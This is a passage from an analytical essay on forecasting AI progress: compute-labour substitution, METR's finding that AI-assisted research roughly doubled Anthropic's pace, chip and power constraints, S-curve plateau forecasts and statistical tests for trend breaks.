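|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1.0× | 1.0× | 1.0× | Impossible |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2.0× | Impossible |
| 0.7 | 2.4× | 3.7× | 5.0× | About 11× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 10× | No limit | 6.3× |
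| 2.58 | 4.6× | 35× | No limit | 4.5× |

When the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour is below 1, adding labour alone can raise research effort only up to a ceiling. Whitfill and Wu show that AI researchers running on a fixed stock of chips could then cause explosive progress only if ideas got easier to find as algorithms improved. They think this is implausible, because if ideas did get easier to find, a constant number of human researchers would be enough to cause an explosion.

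One study estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and compute between 2014 and 2024. When compute is measured as the raw amount, σ is 2.58, so labour is a good substitute. When it is measured as the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest model, σ is −0.10. Negative values are impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labour cannot replace such experiments at all. The results conflict because compute became far cheaper relative to wages, while experiments at the frontier became more expensive as models grew.

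Neither estimate deserves much weight, because there are only 27 observations and the staff numbers include people who do no research. Lacking better data, Whitfill and Wu also assumed that research compute was one third of training compute for every company in every year. The number of frontier experiments therefore never changes in their data, as they acknowledge, so the −0.10 estimate could be badly wrong.

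### The weak-link argument

Many economists expect σ to be below 1 for the economy as a whole. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models output as depending on many tasks that cannot easily replace one another, so the tasks that improve slowly become "weak links". Its growth accounting for key American sectors finds that, within individual tasks, machine productivity has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than human productivity. The gains from automation come mainly from moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines, but the tasks people still do limit total output.

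Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. In Jones's view, growth accelerates only after machines have taken over the vast majority of such weak links. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports that in Jones and Tonetti's model, output is 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion is perhaps detectable some time after 2100.

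Such small numbers follow from the CES formula. If σ is 0.5 and a task accounts for a share s of spending, an unlimited supply of that task multiplies output by 1/(1 − s). For a task with a 2% share, that adds about 2%. In a research group that spends half its budget on labour, unlimited labour could at most double output.

The bottleneck argument is much stronger for a whole economy than for an AI company, where a few kinds of work, several of them coding, make up most of the total. AI can also weaken a bottleneck by taking over tasks that only people could do before. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes this from doing already automated tasks more efficiently. When tasks complement one another, those efficiency gains soon stop helping, and progress depends on how fast AI takes over the remaining human tasks. But the paper's model leaves out experimental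 compute, which could still be a bottleneck after AI had taken over every human task.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best direct evidence on whether labour alone can speed up AI research is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, which found that progress was about twice as fast as before October 2025. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR's researchers spent eleven weeks on the assessment, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on unreleased models, training compute and staffing. They are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Tentatively, they attribute about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and think other causes mattered more in late 2025.

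The headline estimate is that Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

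Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with no change in the rate before or after. That reading no longer fits once unreleased internal models are included.

Outsiders cannot check the most important parts because Anthropic redacted them. METR quotes the company as saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Mowshowitz says the redacted material includes the analysis of possible bottlenecks. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, it also includes METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up and a wide range of other evidence for the acceleration. The public evidence is mainly the benchmark index, so readers have to trust METR about the cause of the acceleration and the absence of bottlenecks, and partly about the acceleration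 itself.

Earlier in the year, other explanations were plausible. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggested that Anthropic might simply have caught up after lagging on the index. It might also have increased its training compute unusually sharply, bringing future progress forward at a rate it could not sustain. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests it might be about five times larger. METR had internal compute data that Todd lacked, and its confidence on this point is a good reason to discount the compute explanation. Part of the gain may also have come from reasoning training, which could be a one-time boost.

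### From a doubled pace to a tenfold labour speed-up

Cotra, who took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version, calculated how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled the overall pace:

1. Effective compute is training compute times algorithmic efficiency, so their growth rates add. If training compute grows as before, algorithms must improve more than twice as fast to double the total. If they used to supply half of the growth, their rate has to triple. If they supplied two thirds, it has to rise 2.5-fold. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
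2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes that the two multiply and matter about equally (σ = 1 and γ = 0.5), so research effort rises with the square root of labour. A two- to threefold rise in effort then takes four to nine times the labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour needed to keep up the new pace rises month by month. After several months of faster progress, Cotra puts the necessary speed-up at perhaps tenfold today.

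Cotra calls the result very uncertain but notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold. A tenfold speed-up here means that each researcher does ten days of work in one day. That is a far larger gain than having ten times as many researchers, because people working in parallel duplicate one another's work and wait for one another.

The second step is the weakest. In the table, raising research effort 2.5-fold takes 6.3 times the labour if σ is 1 and about 11 times if it is 0.7, and is impossible if it is 0.5. Staff reports don't resolve this, because people are poor judges of how much faster AI makes them. The third step is better supported. In the version of Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's model that includes staff, with compute growing 3.3-fold a year and labour 1.6-fold, permanently doubling the pace without extra compute would require labour to grow about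 30-fold every year.

### Bottlenecks that may come later

Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that the doubled pace rules out the strongest bottleneck views, on which more labour would hardly have mattered while compute grew at its old rate. It does not rule out a bottleneck that appears later, which Davidson always considered the most plausible form of the argument. The table shows why it is hard to tell now whether such a bottleneck lies ahead. With ten times the labour, research effort rises 3.2-fold if σ is 1 and 2.4-fold if σ is 0.7, a gap well within the uncertainty of METR's estimate. With a hundred times the labour, it rises 10-fold and 3.7-fold respectively. If σ is 0.7, a company would have seen much the same acceleration so far, but that acceleration would be about to fade.

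Davidson also raises the possibility that many of the best algorithms work only at a larger scale, so researchers cannot benefit from them without more training compute. Cunningham and colleagues accept evidence that algorithmic progress has so far favoured larger scales, but one explanation is that companies looked for such algorithms because they expected to have more compute. If the number of chips stopped growing, researchers might look for, and find, algorithms suited to the chips they had.

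Acceleration can also fade when AI speeds up only part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system whose total compute use is the sum of what two algorithms use, where AI improves only one of them. Progress surges and then stalls, because the other algorithm comes to account for almost all the compute used. Some algorithms also have little room to improve. Code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

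The same researchers calculate how much research effort must rise with each extra point on the Epoch index for AI progress to keep accelerating without more compute or staff. A 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points, and they assume that a 1% gain in research effort produces a 1% gain in efficiency over the long run. Each point must therefore raise research effort by about 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold speed-up in early 2026, after a rise of about 16 points. Spread evenly, that is 9% per point, and the researchers think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They also think the gain per point is increasing, and they do not rule out that it will pass 15% soon. A note on the paper from METR (2026) lists data, experiments and several kinds of compute as possible bottlenecks but adds that the evidence for any of them is not overwhelming.

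### How long chips, power and money can keep up

AI labour runs on chips. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the number of AI researchers is the company's inference compute (the compute that runs trained models) times algorithmic efficiency, divided by the compute one AI researcher needs. Companies already use compute for AI labour on a large scale. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's report from July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. A shortage of chips would therefore slow training, experiments and AI labour together, although more efficient algorithms would let the same chips run more AI researchers.

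If computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, it multiplies about 120-fold in four years. That would take nearly 80 times the electricity if chips became more energy-efficient only as fast as the latest manufacturing generation allows. Better chip designs also save energy, but even if efficiency doubled every two years, data centres would need 30 times as much power. Building that much generating capacity and connecting it to the grid takes years, and local opposition adds to the delay. Cunningham and colleagues cite The Economist's finding that local opposition caused at least 20 American data-centre projects to collapse in the first three months of 2026, and $85 billion worth over three years.

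If compute per dollar also doubled every two years, spending would have to grow about 2.3-fold a year, or tenfold every 2.7 years. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, fast enough in principle to cover this, although outside investors now finance most of the spending. But neither revenue nor investment can outgrow the economy for long. Moore reached the same limit in 1995 when he extrapolated the chip industry's revenue until it equalled the world's output.

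These constraints probably bind over years rather than months. OpenAI's 2025 projection shows compute growth slowing around 2028. A one-month horizon would arrive by about then at either of METR's doubling times. A shortage of chips or power would mostly delay later milestones, such as year-long horizons or 80% reliability on month-long tasks.

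## S-curves in succession and the forecasts of an AI plateau

A shortage of chips would slow AI from outside, but a technology can also slow down because it has used up its own possibilities. Its performance then follows an S-curve, which grows exponentially at first, passes an inflection point and levels off. The usual formula is the logistic curve

y(t) = L / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

where L is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate and t₀ is the date of the inflection point, when y is exactly half of L. The growth rate at any moment is r × (1 − y/L), so by the inflection point it has already halved.

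### How technologies that level off can form a straight line

Suppose that each new AI technology multiplies the time horizon by 16, or four doublings, and that these doublings arrive along an S-curve. The midpoints of successive technologies are two years apart, and about three quarters of each technology's doublings come within a year of its midpoint. Each technology levels off as the next one takes over. The horizon doubles every six months on average, and the growth rate stays within 14% of its average. With measurements as noisy as METR's, the trend would look like a straight line on a logarithmic chart.

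The table shows what happens if the latest technology turns out to be the last.

| Years after the latest technology's midpoint | Doubling time if successors keep arriving | Doubling time if none arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.2 months | 5.6 months |
| 0.5 | 6.0 months | 7.4 months |
| 1 | 7.0 months | 14 months |
| 1.5 | 6.0 months | 33 months |
| 2 | 5.2 months | 83 months |

At the midpoint, a successor would have supplied only 6% of the growth, so its absence would hardly show. A year later it would have supplied half. If the successor and everything after it came a year late, the line would eventually regain its old slope but stay two doublings lower, reaching every milestone a year late. Chipmakers avoided such a gap by extending the use of their old printing method until its replacement was ready, but hard disk makers could not.

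### The theorem

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, used a product of logistic curves to argue that AI progress could soon level off. Their theorem concerns k curves with evenly spaced inflection points:

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here x is time and α, the spacing, is at least 2. Ge and his co-authors proved that f grows like e^(kx) before time 0 and stays within a factor of four of its ceiling after the last inflection point. In between, its logarithm roughly follows

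−(α/2) × (k − x/α)²

which is a parabola that flattens towards the last inflection point.

The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors. Each factor grows at a rate of about 1 until it nears its inflection point and hardly at all well after that, so f grows at a rate roughly equal to the number of curves that have not yet levelled off. With four curves spaced 4 apart, f doubles 22 times between time 0 and the first inflection point. It then doubles about 17, 12 and 6 times between successive inflection points, and once more after the last.

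That is a steady slowdown, which would not look like a straight line on a logarithmic chart. In the theorem, all the technologies grow from the start, so when one levels off, nothing replaces the growth it provided. A straight line requires technologies that begin to contribute only as earlier ones fade. The formula that Ge and colleagues fitted to real data is closer to this, because it includes a technology that arrives late.

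### The fit to METR's data

Ge and colleagues used 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They first fitted a single logistic curve to the 50% horizons and found an inflection point on 6 June 2025, already in the past when they wrote. Then they split the horizon into two parts:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Base and reasoning are each a logistic function of the model's release date, and γ₁ and γ₂ are weights. The reasoning term applies only to models trained to work through a problem step by step before answering, the first of which was OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. In this fit, base models passed their inflection point on 21 November 2024, and reasoning was projected to pass its own on 6 June 2026. Ge and colleagues think larger models and more data drove the early growth until scaling became too expensive, and that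 reasoning then sustained the trend.

They also tried other shapes for the two parts. The table gives each fit's mean squared error and its square root, which is a typical error in minutes, METR's usual unit.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error, minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Single logistic curve | 27 | 5 |
| Two parts, both logistic | 204 | 14 |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 |
| Two parts, both flexible polynomial curves | 512 | 23 |
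| Two parts, both exponential | 2,875 | 54 |

These errors are poor evidence about the shape of the trend. A squared error in minutes depends almost entirely on the newest models. GPT-2's horizon was two seconds, so a curve could miss it by a factor of 100 while adding very little to the total. METR fits its line to the logarithm of the horizon, so a factor of two counts the same at two seconds as at two hours. Only the single logistic curve was fitted to minimise the error in the table.

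The last row shows that the ranking means little. The two-part exponential's error is more than eight times that of METR's exponential. That could hardly have happened if both had been fitted to the same target, because the two-part exponential becomes an ordinary exponential when γ₂ is close to zero.

Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They say that the comparison is not fair, that they tested every curve on the same data they fitted it to, and that their formulas have more adjustable numbers than METR's. They add that the assumption that the two parts multiply still needs validating, and that their model leaves out other causes of progress. They consider continued exponential growth plausible, and wanted to show that forecasts of it are fragile rather than make a rigorous forecast of their own.

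### Why early data cannot fix the ceiling

Kwa and colleagues had also fitted a logistic curve and, as Ge and colleagues note, reported an inflection point far in the future. The two groups could reach opposite conclusions from the same formula because the early part of an S-curve contains almost no information about its ceiling.

If E(t) is the pure exponential that a logistic curve follows at the start, then at every later moment

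y/E = 1 − y/L

A logistic curve falls below its early exponential trend by a percentage equal to the share of its ceiling it has reached. Two curves that start out identical, one with a ceiling of 20 hours and the other with a ceiling of 2,000, therefore differ by about 5% when the time horizon reaches one hour. METR's estimate for a single model can be off by a factor of two in either direction. A trend that starts with a doubling time of seven months has slowed to 7.8 months when it reaches a tenth of its ceiling, and it reaches its inflection point less than two years later.

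METR makes the same point in explaining why it doesn't fit a logistic trend. It has seen no sign of growth slowing, and fitting only the left side of the curve lets small differences in the data produce "wildly different asymptotes". That sensitivity is a good reason to distrust any fitted ceiling, but it isn't evidence that the ceiling is high, because the left side looks the same whether the ceiling is near or far.

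*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis posted online, fits four growth curves to the enlarged task suite. They match the data about equally well but give very different forecasts. An exponential reaches a one-month horizon in September 2028 on average, a curve whose growth accelerates reaches it in November 2027, and a curve with a ceiling almost never reaches it. The reanalysis also tries a curve that goes to infinity on a particular date, but the data barely moved the estimate of that date from the initial assumption.

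The two-part formula has this problem in its most important component, the reasoning curve. The curve's estimated inflection point is more than six months after the last model in the data, so Ge and colleagues had to infer the curve's height using only data from before that point.

The same difficulty affects individual benchmarks, whose scores also tend to follow S-curves. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale and concluded that they had probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Most models still scored near the bottom of the curves for those benchmarks, where a score gives little indication of how soon the steep part will begin.

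### The plateau forecast against later measurements

A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection point. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists the horizons METR measured around June 2025 as 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4 and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. The single logistic curve therefore implies a ceiling of three to four hours.

In December 2025, METR had already estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at nearly five hours, although the uncertainty interval extended below three. Eleven days after the preprint's date of 9 February 2026, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of about 12 hours. Even the lower end of its interval, 5.3 hours, was above the implied ceiling.

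The two-part curve is harder to test because it stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026. Extending GPT-5's horizon at METR's long-run rate gives roughly seven hours on that date. After reasoning's inflection point, the formula allows less than one more doubling from reasoning and less than one from base models, so its ceiling is below about 28 hours. According to Faisal's account of METR's November update, the best models could by then finish tasks that take a person about a work week, or 40 hours.

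That comparison is loose because most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. The pace of growth is clearer evidence. The two-part curve predicted flattening by the autumn of 2026, but METR's update gave a doubling time of 3.6 months, about half the long-run figure.

Ge and colleagues did say that progress would plateau unless there were significant breakthroughs. Someone using their approach could now add a third logistic curve for whatever kept growth going in 2026. But a formula that gains a new curve whenever growth continues will fit almost any history. It can produce a forecast only if someone can judge in advance whether the next technology is coming, and Ge and colleagues accept that this judgment requires knowledge of the field that the curves don't provide.

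### Reasoning training as a change of pace

Ge and colleagues had better support for treating reasoning as a separate driver. In April 2026 Epoch AI tested eight kinds of curve on four measures of AI capability. It fitted each curve to the data up to a cutoff date, predicted later results, and mainly compared the errors up to six months ahead. On three measures, including METR's horizon, two straight lines did best, one for reasoning models and one for all others. The reasoning models started with a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the exact rate is uncertain.

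The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML V2 test, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not used much reinforcement learning on this kind of work. It also notes that the test has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which may be too little to detect a change.

"Reasoning" is also a loose label, because over the same few months developers relied more heavily on reinforcement learning and models began to use much more compute on each answer. Any of these could be the cause. METR found a hint of the same change in its January 2026 revision, where the new line fitted slightly less well than the old one.

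In a succession of S-curves, each technology can bring smaller or slower gains than the one before. Reasoning made the overall trend steeper, but a successor that adds less could slow it.

In early 2026, some forecasters predicted a slowdown. They argued that reinforcement learning had grown so quickly because it started as a tiny part of training. If it uses 1% of a training budget, a company can increase it 101-fold by doubling the total. The next tenfold increase requires multiplying the total by 5.5, and after that reinforcement learning can grow little faster than compute as a whole. They therefore expected doubling times to return to about seven months in 2026 or 2027. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt had raised the related possibility that reinforcement learning would bring diminishing returns when applied to the same underlying model.

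The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026. METR found that the pace at Anthropic had doubled relative to a period that already included the first year of reasoning models. The argument about reinforcement learning may still be right, because its gains could have begun to fade while AI's own contribution to research, which METR credits with most of the speed-up, more than made up for the loss. Published data cannot separate these effects, and the forecast covers another year.

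### The record of forecasts

In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt expected a doubling time of about 170 days over the following two years, because the faster pace earlier that year could have been a one-time bump from o3. His forecast, starting from GPT-5, gives about 16 hours for November 2026.

In January 2026 Cotra forecast a 24-hour time horizon for the end of the year, with only a one-in-five chance of less than 15 hours. By March she considered this much too low. Claude Opus 4.6 had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the suite's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. She guessed in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December if anyone could measure it. She also argued that growth could be faster on very long tasks, because most projects that take a person months divide easily into parts, so an agent that can reliably do 80-hour tasks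 might make continuous progress on projects of any size.

The table compares these forecasts with a horizon of about 40 hours. Some were for the end of December, and another month of growth at the recent pace would make the low ones slightly less accurate.

| Forecast | Date made | Horizon implied for late 2026 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues, single logistic curve | February 2026 | At most 3–4 hours | At least 10 times too low |
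| Ge and colleagues, two-part curve | February 2026 | Below 28 hours | At least 1.4 times too low |
| ryan_greenblatt | August 2025 | About 16 hours | 2.6 times too low |
| 2019–2025 trend, as Cotra extended it | January 2026 | Somewhat under 20 hours | At least 2 times too low |
| Cotra, median | January 2026 | 24 hours | 1.7 times too low |
| Planned Obsolescence, revised guess | March 2026 | Over 100 hours | At least 2.5 times too high |

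Forecasts of very fast growth have also missed. *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid progress published in 2025, included a curve that accelerates even on a logarithmic chart. A commenter on tdo's thread read the curve as showing an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025. METR's figure for the leading model at that point, probably Claude Opus 4.5, was 42 minutes. Yet in November 2026 Mowshowitz judged that the speed-up at Anthropic was several months ahead of the scenario's timeline.

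The plateau forecasts failed because they were based on the shape of the curve, and a new source of growth can start without first changing that shape. Extending the old slope failed for a similar reason. It assumed that new drivers would keep adding growth at the average rate of the past six years, but reasoning and AI-assisted research added more.

A steeper straight line would have done much better. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes on the enlarged suite in November 2025. A year's growth at METR's doubling time for models since 2023 gives about 37 hours, close to what METR found. But the trend since 2019 gives 19 hours, and the trend since 2024 gives about 90. Nothing in the chart showed which starting date to prefer, and the uncertainty in Opus 4.5's own horizon would alone widen the 37-hour forecast to a range of 20 to 84 hours.

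## Tests for telling a broad trend from a fragile one

A forecaster could not tell from the chart of time horizons which slope to extend, because the answer depended on what was driving the growth. The five tests in this section use information from outside the chart.

| Test | Data it needs | Result that supports extending the line | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | The log gain from each cause over one period | Many causes of similar size that could fail separately | One or two causes supply most of the growth |
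| Shared input | The input's growth rate, present level and ceiling | The input can keep growing past the forecast date | It reaches its ceiling before that date |
| Slowest component | Each component's share of the cost or failures, at two or more dates | Slow components stay small past the forecast date | One outgrows the rest before that date |
| Other measures | Trends on measures built in different ways | Different levels but the same slope | Slopes that diverge, above all on the measure closest to real use |
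| Past limits | A list of earlier obstacles and how engineers got past each | Several unrelated routes | The same remedy every time |

### Drivers and shared inputs

The driver test uses each cause's share of past log growth to compute the effective number of drivers, which is low when a few causes dominate. The result depends on how finely the forecaster divides the causes, so a workable rule is to merge any that would stop together. Five causes that each supply a fifth of the growth have an effective number of 5. If three of them depend on the same research budget, they count as one cause with a 60% share, and the number falls to 1 / (0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2²), or about 2.3.

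The largest share also determines how much growth could slow. If a cause that supplies a share s of the growth stops, the doubling time is multiplied by 1/(1 − s). Losing one of the five separate causes would lengthen a four-month doubling time to five months, and losing the merged cause would lengthen it to ten.

The test measures how much growth a failure would remove, not how likely the failure is, so a low number does not mean that the line is about to bend. Transistor counts kept doubling for 25 years with an effective number of about 1.3, because chipmakers kept finding ways to print finer features.

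The shared-input test turns that likelihood into a date. If an input grows by a factor of G each year, it reaches its ceiling after

ln(ceiling / present level) / ln G

years. An input at 1% of its ceiling that grows 3.3-fold a year has 3.9 years left. Halving the estimate of the ceiling brings the date forward by only seven months, so a rough estimate is usually good enough. Growth tends to slow before it reaches a ceiling, though, which makes the result a latest date.

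The test misleads when another input starts driving progress instead. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's January 2026 revision, and other forecasts predicted a slowdown once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute spending. AI's growing help with research may have delayed that slowdown so far.

### The slowest component

Suppose that a slow component now causes a share f of the cost or failures and halves every T_s months, while everything else halves every T_r months. The slow component matches the rest after

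log₂((1 − f)/f) / (1/T_r − 1/T_s)

months and dominates from then on. For the hypothetical agent whose judgment errors start at 10% of failures and halve every 12 months, while its other errors halve about every 3.4 months, the date is 15 months away.

Small samples make that date very uncertain. If a researcher reads 31 failed runs and finds three judgment errors, the true share could plausibly be from 2% to 26%, which puts the date between 7 and 27 months away. Finding 20 in 200 failed runs would narrow the range to 12 to 19 months. Both ranges hold only if the halving times are known, and estimating those requires a second set of failures from an earlier or later model.

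The test can give a false alarm if engineers replace the slow component, as battery makers did with nickel and cobalt. It misses the bottleneck if the breakdown omits the slow component, and reading failed runs won't reveal a skill that the tasks never required.

### Other measures and past limits

Comparing measures is the best check for a missing skill, but a forecaster has to know that the scale is meaningful in both domains before comparing slopes.

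Fithian and Nguyen propose testing a trend by plotting the predicted success rate of successive AI systems against release date, with a separate curve for each of several fixed task lengths from 15 seconds to 16 hours. If the curves lie far apart, the time a task takes humans is a good predictor of whether an AI will succeed. When they bunch together, as they do for 4-minute and 15-minute tasks in METR's suite, a longer horizon reflects only a small gain in ability. They also cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues, in which human time predicted AI success poorly across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. A doubling time for such tasks would mean little, even if the trend line were straight.

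Measures can also agree because they all miss the same thing. Ten automatically scored benchmarks are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recommends comparing several imperfect signals, such as time horizons, privately held benchmarks and researchers' own assessments of how much AI helps them. These signals are more useful together because each is likely to be wrong for a different reason.

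The past-limits test is the least precise. Chipmakers kept printing finer features by several different routes, while designers relied on lowering the voltage to make clocks faster without too much heat. A forecaster who counted only how often each trend had got past a limit would have rated the two equally reliable.

Counting the limits a trend has passed is also misleading because people mostly study trends that have survived, and the next limit may be unlike the others. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for estimating a probability from a short record, gives a trend that has passed five limits out of five a 6/7 chance of passing the next, but it doesn't account for either problem. In AI, larger training runs, reasoning training and AI-assisted research look like three separate routes to progress, which is encouraging. But all three need compute, so a compute shortage could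 slow or stop them together.

### Forecasting the total or its parts

A forecaster who has data on the parts of a total must decide whether to use them. Inflation, for example, combines the price changes of food, energy and other goods. Economists can extend the total from its own past, forecast each part and add up the results, or use data on the parts as extra predictors in a model of the total. *Forecasting Aggregated Time Series Variables* (Lütkepohl, 2009) reviews the classical results on which method is most accurate and the complications that invalidate them.

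If the forecaster knew the exact process behind the data, information about the parts could improve a forecast of the total and would never make it worse on average. Suppose a total has two parts with independent yearly shocks of variance 1. In part A, 90% of any deviation from trend carries over to the next year, and in part B none does. Forecasting A and B separately one year ahead gives a total error variance of 2.0. Someone who sees only the total cannot tell whether a high value came from A and will last or came from B and will vanish, so the best forecast from the total alone has an error variance of 2.48. If 90% carried over in both parts, the two methods would be equally accurate.

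Hubrich and Hendry (2005), in *Forecasting Aggregates by Disaggregates*, point out that the theoretical advantage of using the parts holds for the true process, but the model a forecaster picks from a limited sample may differ from that process. Each part adds numbers to estimate, and each estimate has its own error. Bookkeeping mistakes that assign a cost to the wrong part also distort the parts but leave the total correct.

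Forecasting each part separately can also miss a shared driver, whose effect may be hard to detect in any one part but large in the sum of the parts.

Hendry and Hubrich (2011), in *Combining Disaggregate Forecasts or Combining Disaggregate Information to Forecast an Aggregate*, favour putting data on the parts into a model of the total and selecting only the useful variables to limit estimation error. In their earlier work on inflation in the euro area and the United States, this improved forecasts in some situations but not in others. Bermingham (2011) says it is generally accepted that the choice between forecasting the total directly and summing forecasts of its parts is an empirical issue.

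The case for forecasting the parts separately is stronger for technology trends than for inflation. Lütkepohl (2010) extended the theory from totals with fixed weights to totals whose weights change. In a technology whose parts improve at different rates, the weights change in a predictable direction, because the slowest part's share keeps growing. Adding up correct forecasts of the parts accounts for this change, while a straight line through past totals ignores it and so has an error that grows with the horizon. Using the parts is therefore most worthwhile for long forecasts, when the parts' rates clearly differ and are well measured. With a short, noisy record and a forecast of a year or two, extending the total is hard to improve on.

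Neither method protects against a sudden change, such as a driver of the trend stopping right after the forecast. Hendry and Hubrich found that a shift in the underlying parameters at the time of the forecast changes how accurate the methods are but not their relative accuracy.

### How long a break takes to show

A structural break is a lasting change in a trend's level or slope. The Chow test looks for one at a suspected date. It fits a single line to all the data, then separate lines before and after the date, and checks whether the separate lines improve the fit by more than noise would. If the date is unknown, a forecaster can run the test at every possible date and keep the strongest result. The strongest of many results is often large by chance, so the threshold rises from about two standard errors to about three in a common version of the test. A CUSUM test adds up forecast errors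 as they arrive and signals a break when the total gets too far from zero.

These tests all work slowly on noisy data. If the time horizon's doubling time lengthens from 4 months to 8, then after m months the old trend would have added m/4 doublings and the new one m/8, a gap of m/8 doublings.

METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from about 5 to 66 hours, a width of 3.7 doublings. A 95% interval covers about 3.9 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is 0.95 doublings. The gap from the old line takes 15 months to reach two standard deviations, or 1.9 doublings. At that point, a single measurement has only an even chance of falling below the two-standard-deviation threshold, and it takes almost 22 months for the chance to reach 80%. If the date of the break is unknown, the threshold rises to three standard errors, and an even chance takes 23 months. These figures assume that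 the forecaster knows the old line exactly. Claude Opus 4.5's narrower interval would cut the 15 months to about nine.

Measuring more models averages out independent errors, but not the errors models share because they all attempt the same tasks. Shared errors that shift all models equally don't change the trend's slope, but errors in the longest tasks can, because they mainly affect the newest models.

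In a March 2026 note, METR estimates that 80% of the researchers' guesses at task length are within a factor of four of the true length. The tasks with the longest estimates are therefore probably shorter than estimated. METR suggests that correcting for this could lower Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon by 25% to 40%, though the correction is very uncertain. The horizons of models before Opus 4.5 would barely change.

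The table shows how long the slowdown takes to reach two standard errors if half of the error variance is shared. The one-half share is illustrative, and the calculation treats all the models as if they came out at the same time.

| Models measured | All errors independent | Half of the variance shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 months | 15 months |
| 4 | 7.6 months | 12 months |
| 10 | 4.8 months | 11.3 months |
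| Unlimited | 0 months | 10.7 months |

A few tasks can change an estimate substantially. Removing the publicly available tasks lowers METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model scored high on a few machine-learning research problems among them. That drop is 0.74 doublings, as large as the gap the hypothetical slowdown would open in six months. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), METR's Joel Becker says that adding or removing one task might turn an estimate of 14.5 hours into 8 or 20.

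More long tasks would reduce the shared error, but they are expensive. Lee calculates that at METR's minimum of $50 an hour, one person's attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. Thirty such tasks with four attempts each would cost about $1 million and require enough programmers who could spare a month. A breakdown of failures is much cheaper, and in the hypothetical agent it changes visibly within a year.

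### A forecast with two scenarios

A break in a trend takes so long to confirm that a forecaster has to allow for one before it is visible in the data. One way is to assign probabilities to the trend continuing and to a bottleneck binding, then combine the two forecasts using those probabilities as weights.

1. Choose a starting probability for a bottleneck within the forecast period. Past technologies provide no good base rate, so this is a judgment. Suppose it is 20% over two years, or odds of 1 to 4.
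2. Adjust the odds for the test results. Suppose that a shared input will hit its ceiling within the two years, that a slow component will become dominant in the same period, and that each result is twice as likely if a bottleneck is coming. Multiplying by both gives even odds. But a shortage of the input may be the reason that the component is slow, and in that case the two results are really one. Counting them once gives odds of 1 to 2, or a probability of one third.
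3. Forecast each scenario separately. Starting from a 40-hour horizon, two years at four months per doubling gives six doublings, and two years at eight months per doubling gives three. Suppose that each forecast has a standard deviation of one doubling.
4. Combine the two distributions in proportion to their probabilities.

| Horizon after two years | Trend continues | Bottleneck binds | Mixture, two thirds to one third |
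|---|---|---|---|
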